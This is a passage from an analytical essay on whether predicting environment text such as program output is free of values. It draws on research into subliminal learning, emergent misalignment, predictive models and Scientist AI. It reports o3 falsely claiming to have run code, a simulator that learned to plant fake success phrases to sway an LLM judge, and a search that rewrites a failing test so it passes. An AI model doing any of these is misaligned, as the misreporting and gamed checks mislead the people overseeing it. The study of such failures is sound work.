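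Neither explanation accounts for o3's claim to have run a calculation on a MacBook. Some commentators think that o3 was filling in a human character. People who post calculations online often did run them on a laptop, so the claim is a good prediction of what a person would write, and it is false only because a model is writing it. Others think that training rewarded such claims. Halstead and Westover consider a model asked to work through a procedure in its reasoning, such as trying every possible factor of a number. If a grader sees only the final answer, a model that skips the work and claims to have done it will tend to score better than one that admits skipping it. They add that this helps only when the shortcut gives the right answer. Consistent with this, o3-mini made more false claims about its reasoning when the code contained a comment that the number was prime.

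The Qwen Team saw a related effect in its simulators, whose reward came partly from a language model acting as a judge. The simulators learned to put phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the output of the tools they were simulating, and the team had to add programmed checks that such phrases couldn't influence. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model for a judge's approval can teach it to invent good news, though the setting differs from o3's conversations.

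The explanations are compatible. Models learn the wording of a claim like the one about the laptop from human writing, and rewards could make such claims more common. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models claimed actions they hadn't taken more often than its GPT models, which had also learned from human writing. This suggests that something in the later training contributes, but the two families differ in too many ways to identify it.

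Measured rates are scarce and usually come from developers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 4.8% of o3's responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Its definition of deception included misreporting what the model had done. In a separate test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about scientific charts, and o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This is much like inventing the output of a tool that never ran, because in both cases the model writes as though it had received an observation. GPT-5's rates are much lower, but 2.1% of a chatbot's responses is still a large number, and both models are more than a year old.

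### What markers in a chat can prevent

The model receives a chat as one string. Software starts each message with a marker naming the speaker (usually the system, the user, the assistant or a tool) and ends it with another marker. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the assistant's messages and stop at the end marker. The harness puts the result of each tool call in a new message with the tool's marker.

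Special markers prevent one form of the problem. Some earlier agents labeled a tool's reply with ordinary words, such as "Observation:". Unless the harness stopped the model at that word, the model would write the observation itself, as it had learned to do in pretraining on recorded sessions. With special markers, a harness can stop the model at the end of its message and block it from writing the tool's marker, so no invented text can appear under the tool's name.

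But a marker records only who delivered a piece of text, and the same `120` can reach a conversation in several ways:

| Where `120` appears | What produced it | Did a program run? |
|---|---|---|
| In a tool message, from a real interpreter | The interpreter | Yes |
| In a tool message, from an emulator such as ToolEmu | Another model | No |
| In the assistant's message, as part of a terminal role-play | The model, at the user's request | No |
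| In the assistant's message, after "I ran this and got" | The model | Only if there was a tool call |

The meaning of a marker also depends on training. For its simulators, the Qwen Team put the agent's commands in the user's messages and the environment's replies in the assistant's. The assistant markers, which usually indicate a chatbot's answer, therefore indicate what a terminal would print.

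o3 went wrong in the way shown in the last row of the table. No arrangement of markers prevents this, because the assistant is allowed to write anything in its own message. The harness has a list of the calls it ran, so a program could flag any message that claims a run with no matching call. Catching a model that ran the code and then reported a different number would be harder, because the program would have to compare the message with the tool's actual output, which a long answer may legitimately round or summarise.

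## Whether the environment-predicting part is free of values

o3 may have claimed to run code on a laptop because it was imitating people, or because its training rewarded claims that looked good. Either way, the model picked up a habit from human writing or from a grader. A real interpreter seems to offer no such habits. Anyone who runs `print(sum(range(10)))` gets 45, whether they are teaching a class or attacking a bank. It is therefore tempting to conclude that a model can learn from program output without acquiring any preferences, which we can call the neutrality claim.

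A formula makes the claim more precise. Suppose an agent compares possible actions by their expected value:

```
value of action a = sum over o of  p(o | h, a) × U(o)
```

Here U(o) is how much the agent wants outcome o, and p(o | h, a) is the dynamics term from the training loss. The agent's values are in U and its knowledge of the environment is in p. Predicting environment text trains p. The claim that this prediction is free of values is strongest where the visible text determines the output. The same command would then print the same thing whatever the person wanted, so a learner can't infer anything about that person's goals from the output that it couldn't already infer from the command.

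Even if the environment-predicting part of a model is free of values, it can still learn about values. A forum's moderation program might print `rejected: offensive` after certain posts. The program's rules reflect its developers' values, so a model that predicts its output well has learned what those developers consider offensive. The model can know this without sharing their view.

### Two proposals that keep prediction apart from goals

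Two lines of work on AI safety depend on something like the neutrality claim. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests treating a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world, much like a system that predicts what a camera will show next. The "camera" here is the whole process that turns events into training data, including web scraping, filtering and tokenization. The paper proposes giving the model a situation in which people do excellent safety research, then reading the research it predicts.

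Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking that a predictor is less likely than other AI systems to develop hidden goals. The first is that prediction is a simple goal. A model trained to satisfy human preferences has to learn a very complicated goal, and it might instead learn a simpler one and only pretend to share ours. A predictor already needs a detailed model of the world, and the goal of predicting adds almost no further complexity. The second reason is that the pretraining loss scores each prediction separately, so it does not directly reward a model for making later text easier to predict. They call a model that optimizes only its current prediction myopic.

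Neither reason is a guarantee, and Hubinger and colleagues do not present them as one. They also warn against asking a predictor what another AI system would write, because an accurate prediction of a dangerous system's output could be dangerous. Some critics doubt that the approach would be useful even if it were safe. In the discussion of *The Case for Predictive Models*, a later defence of the idea, one commenter argues that a model used only in this way would have to be much more capable to match a model trained normally. In the commenter's example, developers would have to wait for a hypothetical GPT-8 to do what GPT-6 could have done, and GPT-8 would be riskier.

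The second proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that to be dangerous, an agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. They aim to build an intelligent system that has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities. In their view, a classifier trained by maximising the probability of its data has no goals, because that objective follows directly from the observations. They say the same of a language model trained only to model human text. But they don't want to build on such a model in the long run, because a model that imitates people can also imitate their goals. *AI Safety* (2026), a restatement of the proposal, suggests that imitating human goals could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other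 AI systems.

The newest version of the proposal makes a distinction close to the one between environment text and author text. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) would convert all the training data into two kinds of record. They would record measured values, proven statements and the outputs of executed computations as facts, and almost everything else as reports that someone said something. For example, they would record `120` printed by an interpreter as the program's output, but a forum user's claim that the program prints 120 as a claim the user made on a certain date, and the model would have to estimate whether it is true.

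They also require that training never use the consequences of releasing a prediction. From this and other assumptions, they derive a bound:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor  ≤  C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all predictors with a similar loss, before training favours any of them. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The 2026 paper gives no measured values. It argues that both R and C should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them. The inequality is therefore only as convincing as that argument. The paper also leaves open how to convert ordinary text into the two kinds of record.

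Critics object that the line between predicting and acting is too sharp. In the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter imagines a model that classifies chess moves by quality. If someone plays whichever move it rates highest, the model becomes a chess player, though nothing inside it has changed. Another commenter replies that the difference is one of degree, since a system trained for years on a company's share price would almost certainly become an agent, while one scored only on its own answers is much less likely to. The reply is persuasive about what training selects for, but it doesn't show that a predictor will have no goals.

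### Who chose the programs and the columns

People decide which programs to run, which columns a table has and which logs to keep, and these decisions reflect what they care about. Hubinger and colleagues include scraping and filtering in their "camera" for this reason. Bengio and colleagues explicitly require neutral data selection in their 2026 argument. They think it would be hard to choose data that makes an honest predictor cause harm, but they don't analyze deliberate attempts to do so.

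The 2025 paper contains an example that shows why the condition matters. A classifier that gives one class twice as much weight as another, its authors say, does have a preference. Keeping twice as many examples of one outcome has the same effect on the loss. If the true probability of an outcome is p(o), and collectors keep records of it at a rate w(o), a perfect predictor learns

```
q(o) = w(o) × p(o) / (sum of w × p over all outcomes)
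```

The posted transcripts, in which a 1% failure rate became 67%, are an example of this reweighting. Reweighting doesn't affect output that the visible text determines, because only one outcome is possible.

Templated records are much more likely to reflect people's values. A police database may list arrests, so a model that predicts it well has learned where officers make arrests. Anyone who treats its predictions as crime rates will overstate crime in the places that officers patrol most. The choice of categories matters too, since a form that offers only "married" and "single" has no place for a couple who live together unmarried. Some database entries are author text rather than environment text, such as when a clerk chooses whether to mark an applicant as "cooperative" or "uncooperative".

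A distorted prediction that a command will fail 67% of the time is still not a preference for failure. But an observer may be unable to tell the two apart from the agent's choices, because the agent multiplies probability by utility. It will avoid a command whose chance of success it underestimates just as it would avoid one whose results it assigned low utility.

### One set of weights for predicting and acting

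A language model uses the same weights for both p and U, so training on one can change the other. ActObs trains agents on the terminal's output as well as their own commands, and this made their later commands more varied. ECHO's prediction loss improved an agent even after the researchers had switched off the reward.

Those results show that observations change behaviour, but behaviour can change while values stay the same. Suppose an agent has to free space on a full disk by either compressing the old logs or deleting them. It prefers to compress them because that loses nothing. After training on terminal output, it predicts that compression will fail, since the program needs room for the compressed copy before it can remove the original, so it deletes the logs. A user who saw only the agent's choices before and after training might conclude that it had become more reckless, when it had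 only learned how the program works.

The collapse of some ECHO agents at high loss weights is harder to explain this way. They behaved as though they preferred commands with predictable output, although the loss didn't reward such commands, and the same could happen with any environment text. This is decent evidence against the strong claim that predicting the environment is value-neutral for agents, even if "value" overstates what they acquired.

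Hubinger and colleagues describe how prediction could lead to something closer to a goal. To predict people well, a model has to represent how they plan over long periods. Later reinforcement learning could reuse that planning machinery to choose the model's own actions, since adapting it may be easier than building new machinery. This possibility matters most for author text and text written by AI agents. A model trained on interpreter output would learn to predict the results of commands, which is useful for planning, but the output contains no examples of anyone planning.

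Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, identify two other ways prediction can distort action. The first is the confounding in the `config.yaml` example, where a model treats its own action as evidence of something it never observed. In the second, the model expects its own later actions to be as poor as those in its training data, and so becomes too cautious. For example, a model trained on beginners' sessions might avoid a useful two-step repair because beginners usually get the second step wrong. The first problem can look like an overconfident temperament and the second like a timid one. Douglas and colleagues find that retraining the model on the results of its own actions fixes both. The first problem can't arise when the visible text determines the output.

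### Preferences that travel through numbers

Surprising evidence against neutrality comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time.

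Students trained on numbers from a model without the owl prompt didn't develop the preference. Nor did models that were only given the numbers in their prompt. Similar transfers occurred when the first model, the teacher, wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems, even after the researchers had filtered out any mention of the trait. In one experiment, earlier fine-tuning had made the teacher hostile to people. A student trained on its mathematical reasoning gave hostile or otherwise harmful answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

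The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, and Cloud and colleagues say that the two started training from the same weights. Their mathematical argument explains why this would matter. Suppose that both networks start with the same weights, and that learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights by a small vector d. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs:

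```
change in the teacher's outputs          J d
student's step when it imitates them     s = c × Jᵀ (J d)
overlap between s and d                  s · d = c × |J d|²  ≥ 0
```

The last line can't be negative, so the student's weights never move away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about. If the student started from other weights, its outputs would respond differently to weight changes, and there would be no particular reason to expect a step that matched the teacher's outputs to reproduce the teacher's change. The proof covers only small steps, but the real experiments involved a lot of fine-tuning, so it gives a reason for the effect without predicting its size.

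Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One idea is that a model links certain numbers with certain animals, so that "owl" and "087", for example, become more likely together. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that such a link could mean several things, from the two tokens appearing together in the output to one controlling the other, and that evidence for one meaning doesn't establish the others. The paper also reports that an apparent reversal of the link in two Qwen models disappeared when the researchers compared only numbers of the same length. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes an experiment in which such links contributed to the transfer through number sequences but were not the main cause.

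Others think the student learns something like the teacher's hidden instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) compares the student's training to recovering the teacher's system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a conversation. Two changes that made training more like recovering the prompt strengthened the effect, and produced it in Llama 3 models, which otherwise show little of it. One was to use the same, longer system prompt in training and testing. The paper also cites evidence that using different system prompts in training and testing removes the effect.

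*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers another account, in which the teacher acts almost like a random network that turns a small bias into an arbitrary pattern of numbers. Only a network with nearly the same internal structure could recover the bias from the pattern. This would explain why the effect disappears when researchers shuffle the numbers or paraphrase the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. That account is hard to check on OpenAI's models, where the effect appears most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

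Whichever account is right, the lists of numbers only resemble program output. The teacher model chose each number, rather than a rule or measurement determining it, and the researchers trained the student to give the numbers as its own answers. The lists therefore count as author text under the test of whether something chose the content. Subliminal learning shows that a model's choices can carry its preferences even where no reader would notice those preferences.

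Output determined by fixed rules can't carry such a signal. If a model that loves owls runs `print(sum(range(10)))`, the interpreter prints 45, as it would for any other model. The interpreter also shares no weights with the student, so the mathematical argument doesn't apply. But a model can choose the output by choosing the program. If it writes `print(845, 778, 982)` and a corpus keeps only the output, the three numbers could carry the signal, as could the values a model makes up for a templated record. The printed numbers are safe to treat as environment text only when the program comes before them.

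The risk is greatest when a language model simulates the environment. A developer might fine-tune a simulator and an agent from the same base model, then train the agent to predict the simulator's replies. The agent would be learning from text written by a model with the same starting weights. If the simulator had a hidden trait, the agent could pick it up from the file names and process numbers the simulator invents, but not from its exact replies to simple calculations. Nobody appears to have tested this. The risk is probably lower on the open web, where model-written text comes from many different models and makes up an uncertain share.

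### Numbers with a meaning

*Emergent misalignment* is a related effect. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code. For instance, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

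In another experiment, researchers instructed a language model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. Many of the numbers it chose have dark associations, such as 666 and 1488, a neo-Nazi code. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these number sequences, without the instructions. The resulting model also gave harmful answers, but mainly when the questions were formatted like the training examples.

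Numbers such as 1488 are a clearer case of hidden demonstration than the numbers in the owl experiment. Any reader who knows what 1488 stands for can see that somebody chose it, and a model trained on enough web text can make the same inference. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with such associations from their own experiments with a misaligned teacher, and the student still picked up the trait. The owl effect requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. But a model could learn the meaning of 1488 from ordinary text, so numbers like it might pass on a trait even between unrelated models.

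One of Betley and colleagues' controls helps to show why it matters whether someone chose the output. They kept the insecure code but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned. Both datasets contained the same flawed code, so the code alone can't account for the effect. The difference was what the code implied about an assistant that would write it. If that is the mechanism, interpreter output should be much safer to train on, because an interpreter doesn't choose to print an error message.

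The mechanism isn't settled, though. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. The paper measures how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The format of the training data also changed the strength of the effect. So if program output did affect a model's values, the change might appear first in terminal sessions, and a test that used only ordinary chat could miss it.

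Templated records fall between the two cases. A database of hospital readings has no hidden author, but a table that labels job applicants "suitable" or "unsuitable" may repeat one manager's prejudice thousands of times. A model that learns to predict the table learns about the manager. If a developer then fine-tunes the model to give such labels as its own answers, the records become demonstrations and the model learns to make the manager's choices.

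### Accurate dynamics serve any goal

Even a perfectly neutral model of an environment helps whoever uses it, so neutrality gives little protection against misuse. In the expected-value formula, the probabilities p stay the same if we reverse the sign of the utility U. A model that predicts which login attempts a server will reject can therefore help the server's administrator or an intruder. This is consistent with the neutrality claim, since a predictor that worked only for good purposes would have values built into it.

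Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that predictors can be steered towards different ends. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carrying out the answers. *The Case for Predictive Models* makes the same point about predictors in general and concludes that very powerful predictors and very powerful agents will arrive at the same time.

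Bengio now plans to make use of this property. In an April 2026 interview, the podcast host Robert Wiblin compared Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Bengio said that he had previously put too much emphasis on its lack of agency. He explained that you can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to choose actions. He also said that people using AI to seize power is probably a bigger danger than losing control of it, partly because he thinks he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover misuse.

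A user can also get a harmful plan from a predictor without meaning to. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of asking how to cure cancer and receiving a list of steps, one of which is to build an AI agent. Accurately predicting what a screen will show can also lead to bad choices. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example in which a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera. A model that predicts only the camera's images would predict the same image whether or not the diamond was safe.

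In a terminal, the equivalent of the picture might be a changed test file. Suppose a developer uses a neutral model of the terminal to search for commands that will print `12 passed`. The model correctly predicts that fixing the bug would work and that rewriting the failing test would also work. If rewriting the test is more certain to succeed, the search will select it. The fault is in the developer's goal, which specified the output rather than a repaired program. This problem applies fully to rule-bound text, and better predictions make it worse because they reveal more ways to get the desired output.

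Predictions can also change what they predict. A published forecast that a bank will fail could lead its customers to withdraw their money, causing the failure. If several forecasts would each come true once published, choosing between them means choosing an outcome. Bengio and colleagues would have a separate, audited program make that choice. Predictions can affect templated records, such as prices and server traffic, and text from other models, which may change if the prediction is in their input, but not the result of a fixed calculation, such as the sum of the numbers from 0 to 9.

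### An experiment on interpreter output

These objections leave the neutrality claim in fairly good shape for the output of a program that comes before it in the text. The remaining worry is that the weights are shared, so that learning to execute programs could shift a model's preferences for reasons no one has anticipated. A fairly small experiment could test this. Researchers would make several copies of one open model and fine-tune each on the same number of tokens:

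| Copy | Text it learns to predict | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real output | Programs followed by what they print | Teaches correct execution |
| Shuffled output | The same programs and outputs, wrongly paired | Keeps the same tokens but breaks the link |
| Unrelated logs | Server logs with no connection to the programs | Shows the effect of extra training alone |
| Owl numbers | Number lists from a copy that loves owls | Checks that the tests can detect a transferred preference |

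In the first two copies, the loss should cover only the outputs, and the programs should come from a random generator, so that no person or model picks them. The outputs should appear in messages marked as coming from a tool, because otherwise the model might learn them as its own answers.

Before and after training, the researchers would ask each copy about its preferences, including its favourite animal, and give it Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions. They would also ask it to choose between outcomes whose consequences are stated in the prompt, so that knowing more about how programs work could not change the best answer. Some of these questions should appear inside a terminal session, in case the effect depends on format. The researchers would use a separate test of output prediction, such as CRUXEval-O, to check that the first copy had learned to execute programs.

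With a starting rate of 12% for "owl" and 10,000 answers, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so sampling noise would not hide a change of two points. Differences between training runs are likely to be larger, and the researchers would need several runs of each copy to measure them. If the copy trained on real output changed no more than the one trained on unrelated logs, while the owl numbers had their usual effect, that would be strong evidence for neutrality in that model. If the copy trained on real output changed more than both of the other controls, that would be evidence against neutrality.

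The shuffled copy is trained on false outputs, and their falsehood can itself change a model's behavior. For example, other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice. If the shuffled copy became less honest, it might have learned to give wrong answers, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the effect of true outputs. This is the main reason to include the unrelated logs.

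No published study appears to have run this experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on mismatched terminal replies and on unrelated logs, and Lu and colleagues tested mismatched replies in a text game, but both groups measured task success, not preferences. Studies of subliminal learning do measure preferences after shuffling, but the text they shuffled came from a model. A small model should be enough for a first experiment, since Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters. Researchers would then have to repeat it on larger models and, separately, on templated records, where they would also need to vary who chose which records to keep.
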